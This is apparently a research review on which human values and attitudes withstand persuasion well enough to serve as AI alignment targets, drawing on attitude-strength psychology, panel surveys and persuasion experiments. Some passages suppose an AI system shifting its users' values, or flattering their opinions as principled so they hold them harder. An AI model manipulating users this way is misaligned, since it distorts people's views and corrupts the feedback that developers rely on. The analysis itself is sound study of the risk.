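# Which human values withstand AI persuasion well enough to serve as alignment targets

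## Values as alignment targets and the measurement of attitude strength

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act in line with what people intend or value. No system can conform to human values in general, so developers have to give it a particular record or model of those values, called its alignment target. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines the term more technically as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, a formula that scores a model's behaviour and that training is designed to maximise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method, the data structure is a large set of comparisons. Paid workers rank a model's possible answers, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. In constitutional AI, it is a short list of written principles, which a company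 may draft itself or collect from the public.

Any target of this kind begins with elicitation, a procedure such as a survey, choice task or interview for finding out what people value. The people whom developers consult also talk to AI systems, and those conversations can change what they later report. Suppose a company surveys its users every year on how bluntly an assistant should deliver bad news, and trains the next version on their answers. If a year of talking to a blunt assistant makes some users more approving of bluntness, the next survey will record their approval and the next version will be blunter still. The new assistant is then aligned with a value that its predecessor helped to produce, even though users answered honestly and nobody at the company set out to persuade them. How much this matters depends on which values change under such influence.

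### Values, attitudes and preferences

A survey might record a value, an attitude or a preference, and persuasion works differently on each. A value is a general goal that a person applies to many different situations. For example, a woman who thinks it important to protect the natural world might judge flights, diets and election manifestos by that standard. An attitude is an evaluation of one particular thing, such as her liking for cycling. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, such as her choice of the bus over her bicycle on a wet morning. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) make the same distinction between values and attitudes in *Attitudes and Values*. They add that values are mostly positive, whereas attitudes can be positive or negative, and that values matter more to people's idea of themselves.

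A person who values nature may like cycling and prefer to cycle to work today. A weather forecast can change that preference. Evidence that new cycle lanes delay ambulances might turn her against cycling, even though she cares about nature as much as before. An experiment in which people change their minds about a policy is therefore weak evidence that their values have changed.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that an alignment target should consist of values rather than preferences or goals, roughly because preferences depend on how a person currently understands the options and goals are often just strategies for pursuing a value. They use "value" more narrowly than most psychologists do, to mean a criterion for choosing that is more than a means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants a place that is open and allows an intimate conversation, but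 only the wish for intimacy counts as a value. They distrust one-word values such as "honesty" because one person who prizes honesty may attend to the limits of the evidence, while another attends to whether the words feel true to who they are.

Research on ordinary value words supports the worry. Hanel and colleagues describe a study that asked participants in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to think of situations in which a value such as equality was relevant. Their examples included treating all one's children alike, equal pay for women and men, and abolishing racism, and it was rare for more than half the participants in a country to mention the same one. A series of persuasive conversations could therefore change what a person counts as equality without changing how highly she rates it, and a survey that used only the word would not detect this.

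### Robust targets

Klingefjord and colleagues call an alignment target robust if a resourceful third party would find it hard to push the target towards an arbitrary set of values. Robustness is one of six properties they want in a target, along with legitimacy and openness to audit. They judge that human-feedback comparisons usually lack robustness, because an interested party could bribe the workers who make them or influence those workers indirectly through the political climate.

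Under this definition, a robust target can change, but someone with enough money or skill can't move it arbitrarily. Klingefjord and colleagues hold that people's values change productively over time, as they meet new circumstances and come to understand better what they care about, so a target that never moved would be a bad one. The definition doesn't specify which changes a target ought to follow, a question some theorists try to settle by distinguishing persuasion from manipulation.

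Klingefjord and colleagues also limit their claim to persuasion, factionalism and ideological conflict among well-meaning participants, leaving hackers and malicious actors for later work. They argue that people learn what to attend to when acting on a value only by acting on it regularly, so a rousing speech or social pressure will not easily get them to claim a value they have never used. This is plausible, but their trial of the method on 500 Americans compared participants' survey answers and included no attempt to sway anyone. The definition also describes influence from an outsider. With the blunt assistant, the influence comes from the system that developers are trying to align, which may talk for months to the people it will learn from, and a target that is safe from lobbyists could still be vulnerable to that influence.

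Writers on alignment forums also ask whether human values are "robust", by which they mean that a powerful AI system could safely optimise any of a broad range of value sets that differ slightly from the ideal one. This sense of robustness concerns how much error a target can tolerate, whereas Klingefjord and colleagues' sense concerns how easily someone can introduce the error. A record of values might be nearly impossible to tamper with and still lead to disaster because of one small mistake. If the safe range exists, it protects against modest drift in the values people report, but much less against a persuader who can shift those values as far as they like.

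### Attitude strength and its dimensions

Psychologists who research attitude strength study which opinions last and which change. The standard definition comes from Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty, who in 1995 defined strength as "the extent to which attitudes manifest the qualities of durability and impactfulness" (quoted in Miller and Peterson, 2004). An attitude is durable if it persists over time and resists attempts to change it, and impactful if it affects how a person takes in information and guides their behaviour.

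This defines strength by its effects, so the claim that strong attitudes resist persuasion is true by definition. Researchers learn more by measuring features such as certainty or moral conviction beforehand, then testing whether people who score high on them resist. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, stress that psychologists often speak of these features as if they were strength itself, when they are better regarded as separate predictors of it. Anyone designing an elicitation procedure also needs such predictors, because developers want to know in advance which answers will withstand persuasion.

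Six of these features, usually called dimensions, come up most often in the research that bears on persuasion.

| Dimension | What it captures | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Confidence in the attitude | "How certain are you that your view is the correct one?" |
| Importance | How much the person cares about the attitude | "How important is this issue to you personally?" |
| Moral conviction | How far the attitude rests on core moral beliefs | "How far does your position reflect your core moral beliefs?" |
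| Ambivalence | Mixed reactions to the same thing | Separate ratings of one's favourable and unfavourable reactions, or "How torn do you feel?" |
| Accessibility | How readily the attitude comes to mind | The delay, in milliseconds, before the person presses a key for "good" or "bad" |
| Extremity | Distance from neutrality | The number of steps between the answer and the middle of the scale |

The certainty item in the table abbreviates one from a seven-item scale by Petrocelli and colleagues. *From Traces to Measures* (Simons, Wong and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents rate how certain they are that their attitude toward capital punishment is "the correct attitude to have", from 1 ("not certain at all") to 9 ("very certain"). This item measures correctness, while others on the scale measure clarity, which is knowing what one's own attitude is. A person may know exactly where he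 stands on capital punishment and still think that reasonable people could disagree with him. High clarity suggests that the survey has recorded a settled view, while high correctness shows that the respondent thinks others ought to share it.

Ambivalence needs its own arithmetic because an ordinary scale from "against" to "for" hides it. A person who sees nothing much on either side of a question ticks the middle, and so does a person who sees a great deal on both. Researchers therefore collect a positive rating *P* and a negative rating *N* separately and combine them, commonly as

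(*P* + *N*)/2 − |*P* − *N*|.

On ratings from 0 to 4, a person who gives 4 and 4 scores 4, one who gives 0 and 0 scores 0, and one who gives a one-sided 4 and 0 scores −2. Tormala and Rucker note that such computed scores correlate only modestly with how torn people say they feel, so studies that use different measures may not match.

Measuring an attitude can also alter it. In an experiment by Russell Fazio and colleagues that Tormala and Rucker describe, some participants recorded their opinion of a set of puzzles once, while others recorded it and then copied their answers onto two more forms. Those who had copied their answers later reported their opinions faster, meaning that their attitudes had become more accessible. A long interview about a person's values may similarly firm up their answers.

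A company with millions of conversations might hope to estimate attitude strength by having a language model rate what people write, instead of giving them a questionnaire. Simons and colleagues tried this by having GPT-3.5 apply 19 rating items for certainty, importance and moral conviction, adapted from existing scales, to 4,063 tweets on topics such as abortion and climate change. This cost about $15. After they dropped the items that performed badly, the ratings within each dimension agreed well with one another, with reliability coefficients between 0.82 and 0.97, where 0.8 conventionally counts as good. They then compared tweets that took a stance with tweets that took none, since people who take a public stand should on average hold stronger attitudes. Scores were higher for tweets that supported the topic, as expected, but lower for tweets that opposed it, though the difference for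 opposing tweets was statistically significant only for importance. The model may have been measuring something closer to approval than to strength. GPT-3.5 is many generations old and a current model might well do better, but consistent ratings alone would not be enough to establish that.

### Why a single strength score can mislead

If the dimensions reflect one underlying quantity, it could make sense to average them into one convenient number and weight each person's answers by it. Psychologists argued for years about whether they do, mainly using factor analysis, a family of methods for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many measures. For example, general fitness might explain why people who run fast also tend to swim fast.

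Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, show how factor analysis could support either merging dimensions of attitude strength or keeping them separate. Penny Visser had measured six dimensions of people's attitudes to capital punishment and to legal abortion. An exploratory analysis, which lets the groupings emerge from the data, produced two factors on both issues. One combined importance, knowledge and amount of thought, and the other combined certainty, extremity and consistency between feelings and beliefs. This suggested that importance and knowledge were two signs of the same thing. But when Visser tested that idea directly on the same correlations, the model that merged importance with knowledge fit badly. It scored 0.37 for capital punishment and 0.39 for abortion on a standard index of misfit, where 0.06 or less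 is acceptable. A model that kept them separate scored 0.03 and 0.06.

Visser, George Bizer and Krosnick proposed in 2006 that researchers study the causes and effects of each dimension instead of how closely the measures correlate. Two features can correlate across people and still have different causes and effects, as height and weight do. Eaton and colleagues report a study of voters that took this approach. People who were certain of their view on a policy were less likely to find any candidate acceptable other than the one they preferred, while importance had no such effect. Certainty and importance were each associated with intending to vote, but only importance predicted turnout. People high on both were especially likely to write to officials or attend public meetings.

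Visser is a party to this dispute and co-wrote much of the work arguing that the dimensions are separate. But Tormala and Rucker reach the same view in their later handbook review, and they add experimental evidence. For instance, a manipulation that changes people's certainty does not necessarily change their ambivalence.

Suppose two respondents tell a developer that an assistant should never flatter. One is sure of this view but hardly cares about it (certainty 9, importance 3), while the other cares a great deal about it but is unsure (certainty 3, importance 9). Averaging the ratings gives both a strength of 6, although they would probably react differently if an AI system argued the opposite. The separate ratings would help predict that difference, but the average loses this information.

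### Schwartz's circle of values

Researchers built most of these measures for attitudes to particular issues. The most influential scheme for values themselves comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He grouped 56 specific values, such as equality and family security, into ten types and arranged them in a circle. In order, the types are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Tradition and conformity share a segment. Neighbouring types have similar motives. Benevolence and universalism, for example, both express concern for other people. Types on opposite sides tend to conflict, as the wish for freedom behind self-direction does with the wish for safety behind security. Hanel and colleagues report that researchers have replicated this structure in more than 80 countries.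 The average ranking is also similar across countries, with benevolence usually first and power last.

The circle matters for persuasion because changing one value on it also changes others. In experiments that Hanel and colleagues cite, raising the importance of one type of value also raised the importance of neighbouring types, lowered that of opposite types and did not affect those at right angles. An AI system that made people value independence more might therefore make them value security less, even if nobody had mentioned security.

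Researchers commonly measure the values in the circle with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-RR. It contains 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of the 19 narrower values into which Schwartz later divided the circle. One portrait describes someone who considers it important to form their views independently. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Because some people give high ratings to everything, researchers usually subtract each respondent's average across all items from their average for each value. A respondent who averages 4.2 overall and 5.2 on one value scores +1.0 on it, which indicates its priority relative to their other values.

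Because of that subtraction, if one of the 19 values rises by a full point and nothing else changes, the respondent's average rises by 1/19 and every other score falls by about 0.05. This drop is small and even around the circle, so a larger drop concentrated on the opposite side is a sign of real conflict between values. The questionnaire also measures strength incompletely. A value's score already expresses its importance, whereas an attitude's importance is separate from the opinion itself, and the questionnaire has no items on how certain people are of their priorities or how torn they feel about them.

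### The size of a change

Studies of persuasion use many different scales, so researchers usually convert their results into standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose one group talks with an AI system that argues for a policy, while a comparison group talks with it about something else. Afterwards, average support on a scale from 0 to 100 is 55 in the first group and 50 in the second. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect is 5/25, or 0.2 standard deviations. With bell-shaped distributions, the average person in the first group then supports the policy more than 58 per cent of the comparison group do. The figure is 69 per cent for an effect of 0.5 and 79 per cent for an effect of 0.8. Psychologists conventionally call these three effect sizes small, medium and large.

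Converting shifts into standard deviations can distort comparisons between values, because the same shift looks bigger when people nearly all agree and their answers vary little. On the six-step scale, a shift of 0.3 points is half a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 1.2.

Some studies survey the same people before and after persuasion and divide the average shift by the standard deviation of the individual changes, instead of the standard deviation of the answers. If the two rounds of answers have the same standard deviation and correlate at *r*, the standard deviation of the changes is √(2(1 − *r*)) times that of the answers. When *r* is 0.8, a 5-point shift that equals 0.2 standard deviations of the answers equals 0.32 standard deviations of the changes.

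An average shift of 5 points may mean that everyone moved by 5, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. These are very different situations for an alignment target.

### Stability and resistance

Krosnick and Petty define durability as both stability and resistance, which researchers test in different ways. An attitude is stable if a person gives the same answer later when nobody has tried to change it, and resistant if the person keeps the same answer after somebody has tried. Koriat and Adiv (2011) recall a puzzle that Krosnick and Petty pointed out. Most attitudes seldom change in daily life, yet experimenters find it quite easy to change them.

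Part of the explanation may be that people rarely hear a good case against what they think. In the 1960s William McGuire studied what he called cultural truisms, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth every day. People endorsed these beliefs very strongly but were highly susceptible to arguments against them. Tormala and Rucker attribute this to a lack of practice in defending beliefs that nobody attacks. A truism would look stable in a survey repeated over ten years. If some of people's most widely shared values are like this, their long stability is weak evidence of how well they would withstand an AI system that can produce counterarguments on demand.

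A changed answer also doesn't show that a respondent is easy to persuade. Someone who hesitates between 5 and 6 on a six-step scale might tick one this year and the other next year without being any easier to persuade. Some psychologists hold that people construct their attitudes whenever someone asks, in which case some of the change between surveys would come from whatever was on people's minds at the time. According to Tormala and Rucker, the general consensus is that people can store attitudes in memory and retrieve them, though they may construct some afresh.

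Timing complicates both tests. Someone who changes her mind during a conversation may return to her old view within a week. Such a brief change hardly matters for a survey that a company runs once a year, but it matters a great deal if the developers elicit her values at the end of the same conversation.

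## Surveys that question the same people more than once

Panel surveys, which question the same people more than once, show how much people change their answers when nobody is trying to persuade them, and which dimensions of attitude strength predict these changes.

### Moral conviction and later answers

In *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (2020), Andrew Luttrell and LaCount Togans tested whether attitudes last longer when people see them as moral. They ran five studies on 19 topics. Participants first gave their attitude to each topic, said how far it reflected their core moral beliefs, and rated other dimensions of the attitude, such as certainty. Luttrell and Togans invited them back between two days and two months later to give their attitudes again. The participants were students in the first four studies and online workers in the fifth.

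| Topics | People in both surveys | Average delay | Slope at high conviction | Slope at low conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 454 | 58 days | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Barack Obama, football, fast food, coffee, Muslims | 148 | 23 days | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Gambling, organic food, immigration reform, gun control, police officers | 136 | 5 days | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Genetically modified food, recycling, vegetarianism, Donald Trump, Walmart | 85 | 18 days | 0.85 | 0.64 |
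| Affirmative action, marijuana legalisation, same-sex marriage | 572 | 30 days | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The slopes come from a regression that predicts the second attitude, *A*₂, from the first attitude, *A*₁, and moral conviction, *M*:

*A*₂ = *a* + *bA*₁ + *cM* + *dA*₁*M*.

The slope linking the first answer to the second is *b* + *dM*, so if *d* is positive, the first answer predicts the second better among people with more conviction. In the table, "high" and "low" conviction mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

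For example, two students might both rate alcohol 2 points above the average on the seven-point scale, one seeing drinking as a moral matter and the other as a matter of taste. The model predicts that two months later the first will be about 1.66 points above the average (0.83 × 2) and the second about 1.34 points above it (0.67 × 2). Both move towards the middle, as people with unusual scores generally do when a measure contains random error. The student with more conviction moves less, but they end up only about a third of a point apart.

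Luttrell and Togans report an effect size, *f*², of 0.02 for the alcohol study, which is small by convention. This is the variation that the *A*₁*M* term explains, divided by the variation that the whole model leaves unexplained. If the model explained 60 per cent of the variation in later attitudes, the term would contribute 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 percentage points. Attitudes were fairly stable even when people did not moralise them, which left little room for a larger effect. Across all the topics, first and second answers correlated at 0.75 on average.

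The effect also varied by topic. It was clear for Donald Trump and same-sex marriage, weaker for affirmative action and police officers, and reversed for coffee and recycling. The recycling result is unreliable because nearly everyone approved of recycling both times, which left little variation to predict. Conviction mattered about as much on topics that few people moralise as on topics that many do, so a developer couldn't find the stable answers just by choosing issues that sound moral, and would have to ask each person about their conviction.

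### Certainty and importance

Luttrell and Togans also entered all the dimensions they had measured into one regression to see what each predicted with the others held constant. Moral conviction still predicted greater stability in four studies. In the alcohol study, its effect was similar in size but no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). Certainty predicted greater stability in every study except that one. Ambivalence predicted less stability only in the fifth study, and feeling knowledgeable about a topic did not reliably predict stability in the three studies that measured it.

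Surprisingly, in two of the four studies that measured importance, people who cared more about a topic gave less stable answers. In the study that included Obama and coffee, the slope was 0.67 for someone average on every dimension. Each extra point of certainty raised it by about 0.04, while each extra point of importance lowered it by about the same amount. Someone 2 points above average on certainty alone would have a slope of 0.75, compared with 0.59 for someone 2 points above average on importance alone.

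This is not strong evidence that caring about something makes people change their minds. In the study that included gambling and gun control, the importance effect disappeared when Luttrell and Togans left out the other dimensions, so it may depend on how importance overlaps with them. In both studies, people who found the topics important were also somewhat less likely to return for the second survey, though in one study the difference fell just short of significance. Those who did return may have been unusual.

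Even so, the results are a problem for any plan to rank values by a single dimension. If a company kept only the answers that people rated most important, it might gain no stability or even lose some. On this evidence, ranking by certainty would work better, but only modestly. It could also discard answers that matter in other ways, since importance predicted who voted in the study that Eaton and colleagues describe. And all 19 topics are objects of attitudes, such as Walmart or gun control, rather than values in Schwartz's sense.

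### Moral language in vaccine tweets

*How Emotions and Moral Values Shape the Stability of our Attitude* (Phillips, 2025) summarises a study of attitude stability that used tweets instead of survey questions. A team at Carnegie Mellon and Duquesne universities analysed more than 15 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, posted by 1.7 million people between September 2020 and August 2021. The researchers looked for language about six moral values and measured how often a person's stance on vaccines stayed the same from one tweet to the next.

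Moral language was mostly associated with less stable positions. People who wrote about fairness, authority, purity or liberty changed stance more often, while those who wrote about care or loyalty did so less often. Angry language was associated with more stable positions, whichever moral value accompanied it. Phillips thinks the findings challenge the idea, drawn from surveys, that moralised beliefs always last longest.

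The challenge depends on the assumption that moral wording reveals moral conviction, and there are reasons to doubt it. Phillips, Ng and colleagues built such a measure in an earlier paper, *Moral and emotional influences on attitude stability towards COVID-19 vaccines* (2024), using software to count words and phrases associated with each moral value in 6.8 million tweets. Many of the pro-vaccine tweets that scored for loyalty told a community where it could get vaccinated or celebrated that it had been. Posting a clinic's address reveals little about whether someone thinks vaccination is a moral duty. The data also included retweets, which repeat someone else's words.

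The measure of stance is also unreliable. Phillips and colleagues trained a classifier to label tweets as for vaccines, against them or neutral, and it was right 72.8 per cent of the time. If its mistakes were independent and split evenly between the two wrong labels, two tweets expressing the same view would get different labels 43 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a classifier is likely to mislabel the same person's tweets in the same way. Only 5 per cent of the tweets were labelled as against vaccines, so much of the apparent change must have been between support and neutrality. Someone who shared a news report one day and an endorsement the next would count as having changed stance.

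The results for liberty also differ between the two analyses. It was associated with more consistent stances in the 2024 paper and less consistent ones in the 2025 paper. The papers cover different periods and measure consistency differently, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Loyalty is the only moral value that was associated with stability in every comparison.

Moral wording and reported conviction are probably related but different. A person can use moral terms to win an argument, or hold a conviction so settled that she never bothers to justify it. To find out how closely the two match, researchers would need to ask the people who wrote the tweets how strongly they hold their views. This matters for developers who hope to infer the strength of users' values from their conversations, since people presumably use moral language with an assistant for as many reasons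 as they do on Twitter.

### Schwartz values over the years

Panels that measure values themselves tend to run longer. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch adults seven times between 2008 and 2020. They scored nine of Schwartz's ten types of value and calculated how well people kept their rank relative to everyone else. The correlation averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the twelve years. Self-direction was the most stable value over that time (0.48) and power the least (0.38). Values were less stable in the youngest generation, aged about 16 to 28 at the start (0.34), than among the baby boomers (0.47).

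Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of their own values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47. A 2008 record of the population's priorities would have been more accurate in 2020 than the records of many individuals' priorities.

Correlations were higher in other panels. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart, and found average correlations of 0.69 and then 0.77. In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, correlations between two surveys ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 for the four broad groups into which researchers often combine Schwartz's values. Measurement probably explains part of the difference from the Dutch results. Both studies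 used questionnaires designed for Schwartz's scheme, whereas the Dutch panel borrowed items from an older one and measured stimulation and power with a single item each.

These correlations can stay high even when everyone's values shift in the same direction. If every person in a panel came to rate security one point higher, they would all keep the same rank and the correlation would be perfect. A similar but small shift happened in the Netherlands, where the three younger generations came to value security more and stimulation less over the twelve years. An AI system that nudged all its users in one direction could also leave the correlation unchanged, so anyone monitoring a population's values should track the averages as well.

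In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) tested whether people hold on most firmly to the values they rank highest. They surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. Participants saw sets of five values and picked the most and least important in each, which forced them to set priorities. The average correlation between the two surveys was 0.55. The researchers also calculated quantile correlations, which estimate how closely two sets of scores move together around a chosen point in the distribution. For power over resources, the ordinary correlation was 0.57, but the quantile correlation was 0.25 at the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 at the 80th. Stability rose with importance, as expected, for 17 of the 20 values.

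The scoring may explain some of this rise. Scores ran from 0.25 to 4, and a value scored 1 if a person picked it as most important and least important equally often, so the range above 1 was four times as wide as the range below it. When scores spread out more at the top, quantile correlations can increase there even if people's answers are no more consistent. Lake and colleagues compared these scores with ratings from the same people and again found closer agreement at higher levels of importance, which suggests that the scale isn't the whole explanation.

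Their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Luttrell and Togans's result for importance. People answer questions about values by saying how important each value is, whereas the importance of an attitude is measured separately from the opinion. A person's top-ranked values may well be among the most stable survey answers, even though caring about Walmart does little to make an opinion of it more stable.

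The clearest exceptions in Australia were the security of society and the two forms of benevolence, caring for people close to you and being dependable. The sample as a whole also ranked benevolence and security highest. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms push everyone to act on these values whatever their personal priorities, so personal importance makes less difference. If so, some of the values that a developer would most like to include are stable partly because other people expect us to act on them.

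### Whether unstable answers are attitudes at all

A correlation of 0.5 between people's answers in two rounds of a survey could mean that many people changed their minds, or that the survey recorded their views badly. Political scientists have argued about this since Philip Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) examined a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The answers correlated weakly, and about as weakly over two years as over four. Real changes of mind should accumulate with time, which would make the four-year correlation weaker. Converse concluded that a large part of the public had no opinion on many of the issues and picked answers more or less at random. He called these answers nonattitudes.

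Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency in people's answers to vague questions. A person with a fixed opinion may still waver between "agree" and "strongly agree" if the wording is vague. Achen estimated the size of this error and corrected for it. In the standard version of this correction, researchers divide the observed correlation by the measure's reliability, which is the share of variation in the answers that isn't random error. With a reliability of 0.5, for example, an observed correlation of 0.45 implies that the underlying opinions correlate at 0.9. When Achen applied his own model to Converse's data, he found that nearly all the inconsistency came from vague questions.

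The dispute lasted because both accounts can fit the same data. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, found that an average of 23 per cent of people changed their answer when asked the same two-option question again. On Converse's account, 46 per cent might have no opinion and answer at random, so that half of them switch, while everyone else never does. On the measurement-error account, everyone might have a fixed opinion and report it correctly 87 per cent of the time. About 65 per cent of people would give the same answer three times on either account, so a third interview would not settle the matter. A fourth could help, because the share giving the same answer every time would be 60 per cent on Converse's account and 57 per cent on the measurement-error account. *Measuring Issue Preferences* attributes the length of the real debate, which had then run for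 more than twenty years, partly to researchers' reliance on panels with only three waves.

Later work mostly supports the view that people have real opinions, even though their survey answers are noisy. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) found that much of the apparent instability came from relying on single questions and disappeared when they averaged many questions on the same broad issue. If one question has a reliability of 0.5 and its errors are independent of those in other questions, the average of ten similar questions has a reliability of 0.91. Zaller and Feldman (1992) accepted that almost all the movement in longer panels looked random, but they argued that it was more than error because people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind.

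Jenke and King reject both older explanations and conclude that much of the instability in people's answers comes from randomness in human decisions, which no redesign of the questionnaire would remove. They asked people to choose between two options, such as invented candidates described by a list of attributes, and repeated the question a few minutes later after several similar ones. That left no time for anyone's circumstances to change, and tests suggested that people didn't remember the first question. Improving the wording of four questions from a major election survey didn't significantly change how often people switched answers, and neither did steering their thoughts in the same direction before both questions.

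In one experiment, participants were told that there was a three in four chance that Candidate A was better for them and for the country, then asked to vote for four different offices. The best choice was to vote for A every time, but 45 per cent of participants didn't. Across eight experiments of this kind, about half of participants departed from the best choice in a similar way. Some may have split their votes on purpose to hedge their bets, so the experiments probably overstate how randomly people choose. People may also answer more consistently when asked whether honesty matters, because that is easier than choosing between two invented candidates.

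The same reasoning applies to the Dutch panel, where most of the movement must have been temporary. If the correlation of 0.53 between one survey and the next reflected only real change, and each change built on the last, the correlation after six intervals would have been 0.53⁶, or about 0.02, but it was 0.44. If each survey contained the same amount of random error and real change built up steadily, error would account for about 45 per cent of the variation in scores, and people's underlying values would correlate at about 0.8 over the twelve years.

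*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* is more pessimistic, and rejects the idea that values stay fixed in adulthood. It uses a German panel that followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from their late twenties to their mid-forties. A little over 40 per cent of the variation in scores came from changes in the same person's scores over time. But steady individual trends accounted for only about 3 to 5 per cent of the variation, and much of the rest could be the same kind of noise. The average changes were real but small. For example, the importance of conservation, which combines security, conformity and tradition, rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale over 18 years.

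For an alignment target, noise is easier to deal with than missing opinions, because it largely cancels out when developers average over many people or many questions. It is harder to build a reliable record of one person's values, as researchers found when they asked people repeatedly which of two patients should get a kidney. Persuasion also has to be measured against this noise. If a quarter of people switch sides on a question within minutes when nobody has argued with them, a switch after a conversation with an AI system is weak evidence of persuasion without a comparison group.

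### Stability without a challenge

A value that looks stable in a panel may, like McGuire's truisms, be one that people have never heard a good argument against. Luttrell and Togans suggest two reasons why moralised attitudes last. People may resist the challenges they encounter, and they may also encounter fewer of them, because people who moralise an attitude are less tolerant of those who disagree and may end up with like-minded friends and news sources. Both would produce the same slope in a panel, but only resistance would help against an AI system that raises objections the person's friends never would. To distinguish the two, researchers have to present the challenges themselves, as they do in persuasion experiments.

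Values can also be stable because people's circumstances are stable. Lake and colleagues cite studies that found adults' values changing around emigration and other major life events. The participants in the Dutch and Australian panels had lived through elections, a financial crisis and changes of job. But the Dutch panel ended in 2020 and the Australian one in 2019, before AI systems that could hold a fluent conversation were in wide use, so hardly any participants could have discussed their values at length with one.

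## Persuasion experiments without AI

In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers measure people's attitudes, present an argument against those attitudes, and then measure the attitudes again. If the researchers also measure or alter a dimension of attitude strength, they can test whether it helps people resist the argument, which a panel survey does not show.

### Moral conviction under attack

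Early evidence suggested that moral conviction protects attitudes from change. *Making It Moral* (Luttrell, 2016) describes a study in which Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka put people under group pressure to rethink their opinion of torture. The more participants saw their opinion as a moral matter, the less likely they were to change it. But people who see torture as a moral matter may differ from others in many ways, such as how much they have read about it. Luttrell, Richard Petty, Pablo Briñol and Benjamin Wagner therefore tried to create a sense of conviction in randomly chosen people.

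In one of their experiments, 73 students read a short description of recycling programmes and wrote down their thoughts. A computer then appeared to analyse their responses. It told some students that their thoughts reflected moral beliefs and others that their thoughts reflected practical concerns, but the researchers had fixed this feedback in advance. The students rated recycling, read an essay against it and rated it again. Those given the moral label changed their attitudes less, although the label had not affected their first rating.

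The essay might have persuaded students with the practical label more because it dealt mainly with practical concerns. So Luttrell and his colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 online participants and an essay that also raised moral concerns, and got the same result. Petty remarked in Ohio State University's *To strengthen an opinion, simply say it is based on morality* (2016) that "you can attach the label to nearly any belief" and immediately make it stronger. If so, an assistant that praised a user's opinions as principled could make her hold them more firmly without giving her better reasons for them.

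Both recycling experiments compared a moral label with a practical one, and neither had a group with no label. The moral label may have strengthened people's attitudes, but the practical label may also have weakened them.

Later experiments found that the protection depends on the argument. In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (2019), Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty measured how much people based their attitudes on moral concerns and then gave them either a moral or a non-moral argument against their view. In one of the studies, which Luttrell describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, hundreds of Americans who favoured legalising marijuana read one of two essays against it. One essay argued that legalisation would be costly and hard to regulate, and the other that it would unfairly harm marginalised groups and create exploitative industries.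 The two essays were about equally compelling on average.

Among readers of the practical essay, those who saw legalisation as a moral issue changed their minds less than others did, as in earlier research. Among readers of the moral essay, those who saw it as a moral issue were no more resistant than others. People with moral reasons for their view found the moral essay more persuasive than the practical one, while people without such reasons found it no more persuasive and sometimes less so. The same pattern appeared when the topic was recycling.

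Luttrell's explanation is that people with moral reasons care about getting the moral question right, so an argument that ignores morality doesn't address their reasons. Suppose one person supports legalisation because he thinks it unjust to imprison people for using the drug, and another because she wants the tax revenue. An essay on the cost of regulation gives only her a reason to reconsider. An essay on exploitation may have the opposite effect. On this account, moral conviction offers little protection against a persuader who can find out why a person holds a view and choose arguments to match.

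This is hard to reconcile with the second recycling experiment from 2016, in which the moral label still made people more resistant to an essay that included moral arguments. That essay mixed moral and practical points, which may have weakened the moral ones. The participants had also just learned from a computer that their views were moral, and may not have had specific moral reasons that an argument could address. The experiment had only 100 participants, so chance is another possible explanation.

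Brannon and Gawronski reported a less favourable result in a 2019 conference poster, finding no relationship between moral conviction and resistance to persuasive arguments across several topics. Taken together, these studies support the claim that people often resist practical arguments against a view they hold on moral grounds, but not the broader claim that moralised answers are safe from persuasion.

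Persuasion can also change the conviction itself. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults, who read messages against crime-surveillance technologies and hiring algorithms. Both moral and non-moral messages persuaded people, but the moral messages led them to see their attitudes as more moral, and the non-moral messages as less moral. A conviction score recorded before a conversation may therefore be out of date by the end.

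Besides conviction, another way to identify a person's core views is to look for central attitudes, which are tied to many of the person's other attitudes. In theory these should be hard to shift, because changing one would put pressure on all the others. Brandt and Vallabha (2023), in *Inter‐attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, tested this on 890 American conservatives and two samples of about 1,300 liberals. They used moral reframing, which presents a position as serving a value the audience already holds. Central attitudes were no harder to change than peripheral ones.

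### Certainty after an attack

Resisting a persuasive message can also make people more certain of their original attitude. In 2002 Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty reported that this can happen provided that people believe the message was strong. They treat having resisted a strong message as better evidence for their attitude than having resisted a weak one.
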